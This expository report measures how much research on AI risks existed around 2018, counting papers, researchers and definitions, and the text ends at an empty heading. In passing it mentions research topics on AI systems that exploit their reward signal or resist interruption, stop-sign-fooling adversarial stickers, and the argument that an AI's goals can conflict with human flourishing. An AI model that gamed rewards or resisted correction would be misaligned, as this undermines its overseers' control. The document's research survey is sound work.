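# Had the risks of AI been studied enough by 2018? Measuring the research effort and the gap

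## Deciding what counts as research on the risks of AI

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the harm that AI systems and robots can do and ways to prevent or reduce it. It ranges from tests of whether a few stickers can fool a driverless car to mathematics about machines that nobody has yet built. By 2018 many researchers and donors believed that it lagged far behind research on making AI systems more capable. Checking that claim means counting the research, and the totals depend heavily on which work one includes.

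### The setting in 2018

Most AI systems of 2018 did one kind of thing well. The leading ones relied on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples or trial and error, without a programmer writing a rule for each case. In October, Google researchers published BERT, a language model that beat earlier programs on a range of reading tests. In December, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published its full account of AlphaZero, which had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AI also had clear limits. A team of OpenAI programs lost both its matches against professionals at the Dota 2 video-game championship in August, and when Waymo opened a paid robot-taxi service near Phoenix in December, a safety driver still sat behind the wheel. Factory robots mostly repeated fixed movements, often inside fences.

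People worried about several different harms. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage, and the company decided in June not to renew it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed the same year that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Economists disagreed about how many jobs automation would destroy. Others feared deliberate misuse, such as forged video and automated surveillance.

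A smaller group worried about losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). More capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Many different goals give a system reason to gather resources, and training can give it a goal its designers didn't intend. A capable system's goals may therefore conflict with human flourishing.

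Institutions had begun to form around these worries. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the founding of OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to 2015. For 2016, it lists the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the landmark paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the decision by Open Philanthropy, a large funder, to make AI safety a focus area.

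Many of those who asked whether this was enough were deciding how to use their money or careers. The 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* collects some of their statements. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2016 that a firm planning publicity for a razor blade might have more resources than the whole effort. Such people argued from neglectedness, meaning that they expected more effort to do much good because the problem received so little. In March 2019 a member of the forum LessWrong asked about 2018 directly in *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*. The member wanted to compare progress in ideas in AI and AI safety, but assumed that nobody could measure it and asked about money and researchers instead.

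### The terms

Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it better. Risk research aims mainly to understand or reduce harm from AI or robots. It is the widest term, and includes safety, ethics, security and policy. The research gap is the difference in size between the two, given as a ratio or share of papers, people or money.

People use "AI safety" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means work aimed at preventing catastrophe from very capable AI. Most counts of people and money use this sense. In the broad sense, it means work on any unintended or harmful behaviour of AI, including robustness (whether a system keeps working under odd or hostile conditions), explanation and fairness. The largest counts of papers use the broad sense. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, limit the term to technical research and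 still call it "a fuzzy catch-all".

Some related terms overlap with both senses. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI ethics is research on moral responsibility, fairness, privacy and the social effects of AI. Security deals with deliberate attacks, and some writers distinguish it from safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, defines safety as avoiding unintended harm in non-adversarial settings. Under that definition, a study of how to trick an image classifier belongs to security, but it is still research on the risks of AI.

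Bibliometrics means measuring a research field by counting and classifying its publications. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. One reply to the LessWrong question listed about as many part-time as full-time safety researchers in September 2018, so a headcount would have overstated the work being done.

### Three rules for drawing the boundary

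All these definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which no database records. Anyone counting the research therefore needs a proxy for purpose, and three have been influential.

The organisation rule counts work according to who does it. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the budgets of organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence", the risk that an AI far beyond human ability might destroy humanity or ruin its future. For organisations that gave only part of their effort to this, he estimated the share. He left out near-term policy and mainstream computer science on verification, control, auditing and transparency. He said he excluded the mainstream work because its relevance and budgets were much harder to establish. The rule also admits work that is not research, such as the outreach and rationality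 training included in his total. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) still uses the rule, covering organisations that focus on AGI safety research or contribute significantly to it. One reader objected that dozens of organisations doing some safety work were missing.

The three-field rule classifies research by subject matter. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) divided the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. They split technical safety into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness, and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling a system in operation). They then wrote search queries for topics within each field and adjusted the queries until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. They found no query precise enough for some topics, including verifiability, so they left those topics out of the count even though their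 definition of the field included them.

The expert-judgement rule comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to its *Documentation*, ETO aims to capture articles that "subject matter experts would consider highly relevant" to a topic. It defined AI safety research as research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. CSET staff labelled sample articles by hand. ETO then built a classifier, a program that imitates such judgements, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO concedes that deciding which articles count involves judgement and that its figures are estimates.

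ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls this definition "very broad", yet puts safety at only about 2 per cent of AI research. ETO still excludes research agendas, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and it treats public-policy research as unlikely to qualify. Juric and colleagues count both privacy and policy. The definitions do not fit inside one another, so adding a fixed amount to one total does not convert it into another.

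### Six projects under each rule

A small example shows how far the choice matters. Take six projects of kinds that researchers were pursuing around 2018.

One line of research removes gender bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the bias lies along a direction in the space these numbers define. They removed the component along that direction from words such as "receptionist" and kept it for words such as "queen". *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a 2018 method that confines gender information to one part of the list, so that a user can remove that part.

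Another project studies adversarial images, which are designed to make a system fail. Toner and Acharya give the example of small stickers that cause a program to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A third project works out how fast a factory robot's arm can move beside a worker without injuring them on contact. The arm follows a fixed program and does not learn. A fourth uses formal verification to prove mathematically that, under stated assumptions, a neural network steering a vehicle will keep it within set limits.

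The last two are very different. One is a theory of AGI goals, about the conditions under which a very capable system would let its operators correct it. Suppose it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit included in Farquhar's count. The other applies reinforcement learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, to hospital records to suggest treatments.

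| Project | Organisation rule | Three-field rule | Expert-judgement rule | Risk research, widest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing bias from word embeddings | Out | In (fairness) | In | In |
| Adversarial images | Out | In (robustness) | In | In |
| Safe speed for a factory robot | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Formal verification of a controller | Out | In, but the searches miss it | In | In |
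| Theory of AGI goals | In | In (value alignment) | Borderline | In |
| Reinforcement learning on hospital data | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| **Total** | **1** | **4 (3 in practice)** | **3 or 4** | **5** |

Several of these verdicts could easily change. If the people studying adversarial images worked in OpenAI's safety team, the organisation rule would give two projects instead of one, even though the research would be the same. The AGI theory is borderline for ETO, which includes alignment but is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem. The robot arm fails both topic-based rules because it is not an AI system, so any count of AI papers will miss much ordinary robot safety engineering. If the arm had a camera and a learned model that slowed it when a person approached, it could enter ETO's count as research on AI that interacts with people.

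A project can count under these rules even if it didn't work. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two methods of removing gender bias from word embeddings and found that they mostly hid it, because the distances between supposedly neutral words still carried the gender information. The work on removing bias still counts because the count measures effort.

The hospital project is neither risk research nor capability research, because it uses an existing method for a medical purpose and does not make AI more capable in general. Much of what databases file under AI is like this, and someone replying to the LessWrong question warned that "capabilities researchers" is a fuzzy category for that reason. How such work is classified can change the gap a lot. Someone who applies the organisation rule and counts everything outside it as capability research would find five capability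 projects here for every safety project. Under the definitions above, there are five risk projects and no capability projects.

### The case for a wide count and for a narrow one

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to cover every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the name matters because the limits of a discipline affect who works with whom, which experts politicians consult and what gets priority. They think a wide definition would lead researchers on bias and on catastrophe to weigh their proposals on merit. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add that equating safety with existential risk shuts out people who work on safety for other reasons and may turn sceptics of that risk against safety measures in general. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported both criticism and praise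 from within the field for extending the term to matters such as bias.

For the narrow count, the best argument concerns relevance. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tries to estimate how much ordinary academic work helps with AGI alignment, and gives the relevant share of academic AI research as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Here C is the share of AI work on capabilities and S the share on short-term safety. CS is the part of capability work that also serves short-term safety, as robustness work often does, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also serves long-term safety. SL multiplies both terms, so the size of academia makes no difference if SL is near zero. If SL is even moderately large, the organisation rule misses a lot of relevant work. The post's author guessed that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated organisations'.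 A commenter replied that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. Another said that nobody would call animal welfare well served just because many academics study animals.

No definition can settle the value of SL. A narrow count suits a question about catastrophe from AGI and a wide count suits a question about harm from AI in general, so a figure from one count cannot answer the other question. The choice of definition also distorts trends. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis of machine-learning papers, linked 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to the safety organisations or funders it tracked, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. A count by organisation would therefore miss most of the growth.

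To judge the claim about 2018, we start with papers, which are public and can be sorted by machine using a rule. We then turn to people and money, for which the records are less complete. Totals can hide gaps, so we next check which risks the research covered, in software and in robots. It makes sense to set a standard for "enough" only after these steps, and then to work out what funding and institutions would have met it.

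## Counting the papers

Papers are the easiest part of a research effort to count because they are public and dated, anyone can repeat a search, and the same search criteria can cover thirty years. Even so, counts from around 2018 differ enormously. One search found only nine journal articles on the risks of AGI from all years up to 2018. Another project's figures imply more than 3,000 articles on AI safety in 2018 alone.

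Counting papers requires a corpus, which is the collection of papers to search, and a test for picking out the relevant ones. The test's precision is the share of selected papers that are relevant, and its recall is the share of relevant papers that it selects. Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of the selected papers. Checking recall requires looking for relevant papers among everything the test rejected, which few people who count papers do.

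### Ethics words in titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 words related to ethics. Of these papers, 50,756 came from journals and 59,352 from six conferences. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general, NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and ICML cover machine learning, and ICRA and IROS cover robotics. The researchers took the search words from published lists of ethical issues and from the topics of a new conference on AI, ethics and society. They dropped words that usually meant something else, such as "control" in robotics, and then removed irrelevant matches by hand.

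They found very little. The table adds up their yearly figures for the six conferences.

| Conference | Papers in the corpus | Matches, all years to 2017 | Matches in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 7,179 | 55 | 8 |
| IJCAI | 7,723 | 40 | 9 |
| NIPS | 6,509 | 16 | 3 |
| ICML | 3,568 | 7 | 3 |
| ICRA | 19,368 | 31 | 1 |
| IROS | 15,005 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **59,352** | **169** | **24** |

Prates and colleagues' averages for 2017 imply roughly 2,800 papers at the four AI conferences, so the 23 matches there come to about 0.8 per cent. A title with two of the words counts twice, so the share of papers may be lower still. The total for all six conferences had risen from 13 in 2015. The two robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, had no such rise, with four matches between them from 2012 to 2017.

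The main weakness is the list of words, which includes "security" and "law" but lacks "safety", "fairness" and "transparency", and has "bias" only in the phrase "machine bias". The well-known paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings appeared at NIPS in 2016, and its title contains none of the 28 words. The count would also miss a robotics paper about safe speeds near people unless its title included a listed word such as "responsibility". The word "fooling" catches some studies of adversarial images, but "adversarial" isn't on the list. The count therefore measures the vocabulary of ethics, which is only a part of risk research.

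Some of the journal figures, by contrast, look too high. For a group of AI journals published by the engineering society IEEE, the paper reports 94 matches in 2017, or about 0.14 per title, and 0.32 per title in 1992. Elsewhere it gives a peak of 0.08 for computing journals. It seems implausible that a third of AI articles in 1992 dealt with ethics. The manual check may have missed technical uses of a word, such as "law" in "control law", or the column may contain an error.

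For comparison, the authors also counted two lists of ordinary AI terms, one "classical" and one "trending", and both appeared far more often than the ethics words. But the lists include very general words, such as "learning", "robot" and "navigation", which will turn up in many titles at a robotics conference whatever the papers are for. The comparison confirms that ethics was a minor subject but gives no usable ratio of capability research to risk research.

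Searching only titles raises another worry, since authors might discuss ethics in their abstracts and leave it out of their titles. Prates and colleagues tested this on papers whose abstracts they had as text. When an ethics word appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.53 per cent of the time. For their other keywords, the figure was 8.71 per cent. Let E stand for the number of ethics words and K for the number of other keywords, with the subscript m for the count in titles and t for the true count in abstracts. Then

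E_m ≈ 0.1153 × E_t and K_m ≈ 0.0871 × K_t,

and dividing one by the other gives

K_t / E_t ≈ (0.1153 / 0.0871) × (K_m / E_m) ≈ 1.32 × (K_m / E_m).

If titles contain 100 other keywords for every ethics word, abstracts should contain about 132. Searching abstracts would therefore widen the gap. The paper also concludes this in its text, but its printed inequality, K_m/E_m > K_t/E_t, implies the opposite and must be a mistake.

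As another check, they counted ethics words in AAAI and NIPS abstracts and found almost the same frequencies as in titles, with peaks near 0.01 and 0.004. But if only 11.53 per cent of the ethics words in abstracts also appear in the title, abstracts should have nearly nine times as many matches. The two results are inconsistent, so the factor of 1.32 deserves little weight. This kind of correction also can't make up for words missing from the list.

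The authors expected some readers to object that ethics research went to workshops. They replied that it had still been missing from the main tracks of the leading conferences, where they thought it should perhaps have its own tracks. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly compilation of data on AI, extended their count to 2019. Matches had grown since 2015, but the average per title at the major conferences remained low. The count left out two specialised conferences that by then also took papers of this kind, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency. The AI Index team said it was surprised by how little data there was on AI ethics.

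### Searches of the journals

For *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Vakkuri and Abrahamsson (2018) searched five databases on 11 March 2018 for papers with both "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" among their keywords or subjects. They wanted to know which terms scholars used, not how large the field was. The search returned 1,062 records. They cut these to 588 by filtering for document type, source type and language, then removed 148 duplicates, 237 papers from before 2012 and 76 that were not academic articles. They excluded another 44 that were not in English, had no full text available or had no author keywords. That left 83 articles.

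The 83 papers are a minimum. Sixteen others were excluded only because they listed no keywords. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson noticed that bias, fairness and transparency hardly appeared among the keywords they collected, and that branches of AI such as machine learning didn't appear at all. They suspected that researchers in those branches discussed ethics under other labels, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss their work.

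McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) ran a much narrower search on 26 August 2020 for *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. They looked for articles that contained both a term for very capable AI, such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" or "technological singularity", and a word such as "risk", "safety" or "threat". Scopus returned 61 records, Web of Science 58 and the Association for Computing Machinery's database 17. Removing 39 duplicates from these 136 records left 97. The reviewers rejected 80 after reading titles and abstracts, and six more after reading the full text. They then examined 18 candidates from the bibliographies of the remaining 11 articles and accepted five, which brought the final total to 16.

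Nine of the 16 papers had appeared by the end of 2018: two in 2012, two in 2014, three in 2017 and two in 2018. Another five appeared in 2019 and two in 2020.

The database query found 11 of the 16 articles, and the other five came from bibliographies. The query therefore found at most 69 per cent of the eligible articles, and probably fewer, because any article that the query missed and nobody in the group cited would not have been counted. The search terms did not include "friendly AI", or "superintelligence" on its own, although both recur among the keywords that Vakkuri and Abrahamsson collected.

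The rules for inclusion affect the count more than the search query does. McLean and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles and excluded conference papers, preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), books and reviews. As they acknowledge, computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences, and people working on AGI safety often posted theirs online. The rules excluded Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and MIRI's 2015 AAAI workshop paper on how to build an AI that lets people correct it. They also excluded the proposals that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers posted in 2018 for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. An earlier review of catastrophic AGI risk, which McLean and colleagues discuss, cites 314 sources, fewer than a third of them journal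 articles.

The reviewers justify their strict rules by arguing that public bodies and regulators rely on peer-reviewed literature, and may not take a risk seriously if few such articles describe it. Nine is about right for an official who wanted journal articles on AGI risk in 2018, but it is far too low as a measure of how much research existed.

### Growth topic by topic

Juric and colleagues' search, on 26 January 2020, covered the years from 1985 to 2019. Conference papers made up 47.71 per cent of their documents, and journal articles 39.89 per cent. They show the yearly numbers only in charts, but "machine learning" appears 3,052 times among the article keywords, so the collection contains thousands of papers.

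They found strong growth since 2015, spread unevenly between topics. Work on interpretability and explanation, which tries to show why a system gives its answers, added the most papers. AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010. Research on adversarial examples also grew strongly, as did research on value alignment, though from a low base. Fairness and privacy grew only slightly. Work on systems that exploit their reward signal, or that resist interruption, was only beginning. There was little research on AI policy until 2018, but it then grew quickly for two years. Even in January 2020, they found too little of it to make ranking the journals worthwhile.

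Some of these results come from the wording of the search queries, which the authors print in full. To find policy research, they searched for the exact phrases "AI policy" and "AI governance". A 2014 legal article on who pays when a driverless car crashes would not match unless it used one of those phrases. The authors' own list of policy surveys includes the 2016 preprint *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains neither phrase. Part of the sudden growth in 2018 may therefore come from people adopting these phrases for work that lawyers and political scientists were already doing under other names.

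The fairness query has a similar fault. A paper had to contain "ethics" as well as a word such as "bias" or "fairness", and a technical paper on fair classifiers may never mention ethics. The query for value alignment also required "ethics", so both topics probably had more papers than the queries found.

Interpretability has the opposite problem, because its query matched any paper that combined "interpretable" or "interpretability" with "artificial intelligence". The three journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200), which all publish a lot of applied engineering. Frequent keywords included decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929), both long-established methods. An engineer may call a decision tree interpretable to promote it, without thinking about reducing harm. The topic that drove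 most of the growth therefore also has the least certain link to safety.

Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries for precision but did not measure recall. The limitations they list include over- and underestimation from the queries and the growing number of places to publish, which raises the count for almost any subject.

### The broadest count

ETO, the Georgetown data project with the expert-judgement rule, estimates a larger total of about 45,000 articles related to AI safety released between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output rose by 312 per cent over that period, yet safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. The count includes journal articles, conference papers and preprints, but only those with English titles and abstracts, so it omits work published only in Chinese.

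ETO's online almanac now covers 2019 to 2024 and no longer gives a figure for 2018. One can estimate it from the totals. A rise of 312 per cent means that output in 2023 was 4.12 times output in 2018. If growth was constant over the five years, the yearly factor was

4.12^(1/5) ≈ 1.327.

Call the number of articles in 2018 N. The six years together then come to

N × (1 + 1.327 + 1.327² + 1.327³ + 1.327⁴ + 1.327⁵) ≈ 13.65 × N.

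Setting this equal to 45,000 gives N ≈ 3,300.

However, growth was not constant, and ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023. If much of the growth came at the end, the middle years had fewer articles than constant growth would give, so 2018 must have had more for the total to reach 45,000. In the extreme case, output stayed level from 2018 to 2022 and then jumped to 4.12 times that level in 2023. The estimate for 2018 would then be 45,000 / 9.12, or about 4,900.

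As a cross-check, the previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reports about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022 and growth of 315 per cent. The same method gives about 2,200 articles for 2017 and 2,900 for 2018. The true figure on this definition was probably between 3,000 and 5,000.

The editions don't match well enough for anything more exact, as the American figures show. ETO first credited American authors with 40 per cent of 30,000 articles, or 12,000. A year later it credited them with 30 per cent of 45,000, or 13,500. The current almanac lists 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of a total that must be near 56,000. American output rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to the same almanac, so dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the American total. But the total fell by more than 1,600. ETO must have changed its data or its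 classifier between editions, so they can't be treated as one series.

Because safety articles are rare, small classification errors can also inflate the count. If 45,000 articles are 2 per cent of AI research, there were about 2.25 million AI articles in those six years. A classifier that wrongly labelled 1 in 200 of the others as safety research would add about 11,000 articles, almost a quarter of the safety total. ETO warns that its model sometimes produces false positives.

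The average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, so 2 per cent of the articles drew about 3.5 per cent of the citations. The existing safety work was getting somewhat more attention than its volume suggests, though fashionable subjects also attract more citations.

### The share from 2019 to 2026

Since 2018, language models have made it possible to classify every paper at a conference from its abstract rather than by matching words. Two analyses from 2026 do this. One, which the previous section used to trace papers to safety organisations, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR (another large machine-learning conference), ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The other, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva was investigating whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and also measured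 the size of the field.

Both use "AI safety" in a sense close to the narrow one, to mean work on aligning, understanding or securing very capable systems. They treat ethics as a separate category, and the ordinary reliability of less capable systems as another.

| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
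| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | – |

Neither analysis covers 2018. If the share of safety papers that year was no higher than in 2019, the three machine-learning conferences had fewer than ten in total. The steep rise came between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers made up between 5 and 7 per cent of papers at the ten conferences throughout the period, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

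Silva checked the labels more carefully than most. A first pass by a language model kept 8,374 papers as possible safety or ethics work. A second pass checked whether that concern was a main aim of each paper or a side note, and confirmed 6,408 of them, 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. A model from another company then repeated both steps on samples. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers in the first pass and on 85 per cent of the decisions about whether to confirm a paper. The second figure overstates their agreement, because most papers passed and the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the paper's authors reviewed 34 of the disagreements about confirmation and agreed with the original model in 29. This check would not have caught errors that both models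 made.

The two columns of the table do not independently confirm each other. The ten conferences in one analysis include all three in the other, and both analyses count 3,669 papers from those three for 2020. Both also used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and almost the same four classes, so a fault in the classification scheme would affect both.

Silva's rules exaggerate the growth because they count an attack that tricks an image classifier as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model as safety research. Researchers who studied adversarial attacks in 2018 mostly worked on images, because today's large language models did not exist. Someone who later studied the same question in language models would appear in the data as a new safety researcher. This accounts for some of the increase since 2020, but it can hardly explain most of the rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

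### Why the shares differ

The three shares are 0.3 per cent for 2019, 2 per cent for 2018 to 2023 and 8.3 per cent for 2026. They can all be right, because they cover different years and use different definitions and collections of papers.

Part of the difference comes from the years covered. ETO's 2 per cent is an average over a period that ended before the steep rise of 2024. From 2019 to 2023 the three machine-learning conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215 (0.9 per cent) were on safety. That is about half ETO's figure for nearly the same years.

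The rest of that difference is probably due to how safety is defined. ETO counts research on the robustness and explanation of ordinary systems as safety research, while the conference analyses put it in a separate class. Silva compared the ten-conference results with another classification of overlapping conferences that included robustness and explanation under safety. The ethics labels agreed closely, but the safety class was wider in the other classification.

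The collections also differ. Leading machine-learning conferences publish a small and unusual part of AI research, with a strong emphasis on new methods and, recently, on language models. The 2.25 million articles behind ETO's percentage include huge numbers that apply existing methods to crops, bridges or medical scans, and few of their authors have reason to write about safety. Silva counted 160 safety papers at ten conferences in 2023, while the constant-growth estimate for ETO's collection that year is about 13,600. Safety papers could therefore make up 6 or 8 per cent of conference papers but a much lower share of AI research as a whole.

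In 2020, safety and ethics together made up 352 of the 6,946 papers at Silva's ten conferences, or 5.1 per cent. This count leaves out reliability, so it does not cover risk research in the widest sense. But the ten conferences include some devoted to ethics, and two of them supplied 138 of that year's papers.

These figures also suggest that a search of titles misses many ethics papers. About 60 per cent of the ethics papers from 2020 to 2022 appeared at the general conferences. If the same held for 2020 alone, roughly 190 of the 6,808 papers at those conferences dealt with ethics, or 2.8 per cent. Prates and colleagues found about 0.8 per cent at four AI conferences in 2017. Interest grew between 2017 and 2020, and the conferences differ somewhat, but a good part of the difference probably comes from papers whose titles contained none of the 28 search words.

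About 1 in 300 papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 concerned AI safety in the narrow sense. About 1 in 50 papers across AI research in 2018–2023 concerned safety in ETO's broad sense, and the proportion in 2018 itself was lower if safety grew faster than the rest of AI. About 1 in 20 papers at the ten conferences in 2020 dealt with either safety or ethics. All three ratios overstate the gap between risk research and capability research, because the remaining papers include work, like the hospital project above, that belongs to neither.

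Risk research lagged far behind under every one of these definitions, even though its size varies by a factor of 15. The counts are a weaker measure of effort, because they give a four-page conference paper the same weight as the result of three years' work. A paper from 2018 also usually reports research from 2017 or before, so people who entered the field in 2018 hardly appear in that year's figures.

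Database searches for papers miss some research. Juric and colleagues point out that a considerable amount of interesting work on AI safety appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments. Some organisations, including MIRI, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of their work. One can still try to count the people who were doing this research.

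## Counting the people

A list of names rarely shows how much of each person's time goes to safety, so headcounts involve more guesswork than paper counts.

### How to make a headcount

Most people who count safety researchers begin with a list of organisations. They add up the relevant staff at each one, counting anyone who works part-time or only partly on safety as a fraction of a full-time worker. A policy institute with 20 staff who spend a quarter of their time on AGI would add 5 full-time equivalents (FTE) to the total.

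*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the largest recent count of this kind. Its author reports searching the web for organisations, looking at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and then making "an intuitive guess" for each. Readers soon found errors. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTE credited to the centre did relevant work. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. An academic who works on technical safety expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, because many people do such work outside any organisation with "AI safety" in its description.

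### Safety researchers in 2018

The most useful figures for 2018 are in the replies to the LessWrong question of March 2019. One person had made a spreadsheet in September 2018 that listed 37 researchers focused on safety, plus those at MIRI, and another 38 who worked on safety part-time. Most of the 37 were concerned with AGI and had at least PhD-level training. Another reply put the Berkeley branch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers working on alignment. Even this small centre was hard to count, because new doctoral students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on.

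The spreadsheet probably already included the Berkeley researchers, so adding them would count them twice. The reply didn't include a number for MIRI. If MIRI had 10 to 15 researchers, the full-time total was about 50. The 38 part-timers would add 19 FTE if they spent an average of half their time on safety, but only about 4 if they spent a tenth. That makes a total of 50 to 70 FTE.

Other estimates for those years are similar. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, its first GPT language model, in June 2018. The September spreadsheet's total is 85 or 90 if each part-timer counts as one person, so the spreadsheet and Transformer's estimate may differ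 mainly in how they treat part-time work.

### Capability researchers in 2018

Nobody had a list of capability researchers, so a LessWrong user estimated their number from conference attendance and company staff. About 8,500 people attended NeurIPS in 2018 and about 4,000 attended ICML. Google AI had about 2,000 researchers, and DeepMind had about 700 staff, some 400 of them with PhDs, according to reports from December 2017. The user suggested a rough figure of 10,000 and would have been surprised if a careful estimate had differed from it by more than a factor of ten.

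With 50 safety researchers, the ratio is

50 / 10,000 = 1 to 200.

If there were between 1,000 and 100,000 capability researchers, the ratio was between 1:20 and 1:2,000. A figure as low as 1,000 is hard to believe because Google AI alone had twice that many researchers, although not all of them worked on capabilities.

Other counts from the period help narrow the range. Element AI, a Canadian company, searched LinkedIn for people with the right training. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that the company found 22,064 people with PhDs who could work on AI research and applications. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, the search covered people who had earned their PhDs since 2015, which would leave out most senior researchers. Element AI thought only about a quarter of those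 it found knew the technology well enough to help turn research into applications.

A year later the company instead counted 22,400 authors at the top AI conferences of 2018, about 4,000 of whom had done work with a notable effect on the industry, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. This total is almost equal to the earlier one but only weakly confirms it, because many people would have a recent PhD or a conference paper but not both.

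Other estimates were much larger. According to CSET's *US AI Workforce*, the Chinese company Tencent estimated that there were 300,000 researchers and practitioners, and the AI firm Diffbot estimated that over 700,000 people were skilled in machine learning. CSET attributes such differences to both definitions and measurement methods.

| Who counts as working on AI | Number | For each of 50 safety researchers |
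|---|---|---|
| Conference authors with notable influence, 2018 | 4,000 | 80 |
| LessWrong estimate of capability researchers, 2018 | 10,000 | 200 |
| People with PhDs able to work on AI, 2018 | 22,064 | 440 |
| All authors at top AI conferences, 2018 | 22,400 | 450 |
| Researchers and practitioners (Tencent) | 300,000 | 6,000 |
| People skilled in machine learning (Diffbot) | 700,000 | 14,000 |

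Tencent and Diffbot included people who use AI in their jobs, most of whom were not trying to advance it. A ratio of 50 safety researchers to 300,000 "AI researchers" therefore compares a research specialty with a workforce. The other four rows come closer to capability research and give ratios between 1 to 80 and 1 to 450. They are also imperfect, because conference authors include students with a single paper and people who apply AI to medicine, but not company engineers who never publish.

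The paper counts offer a rough check on the September spreadsheet. About 1 in 300 papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 dealt with safety in the narrow sense. If the same share of the 22,400 authors Element AI counted worked on safety, about 75 people did. That is close to the spreadsheet's total, even though some people on it, especially at MIRI, rarely published at conferences.

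### The people outside the count

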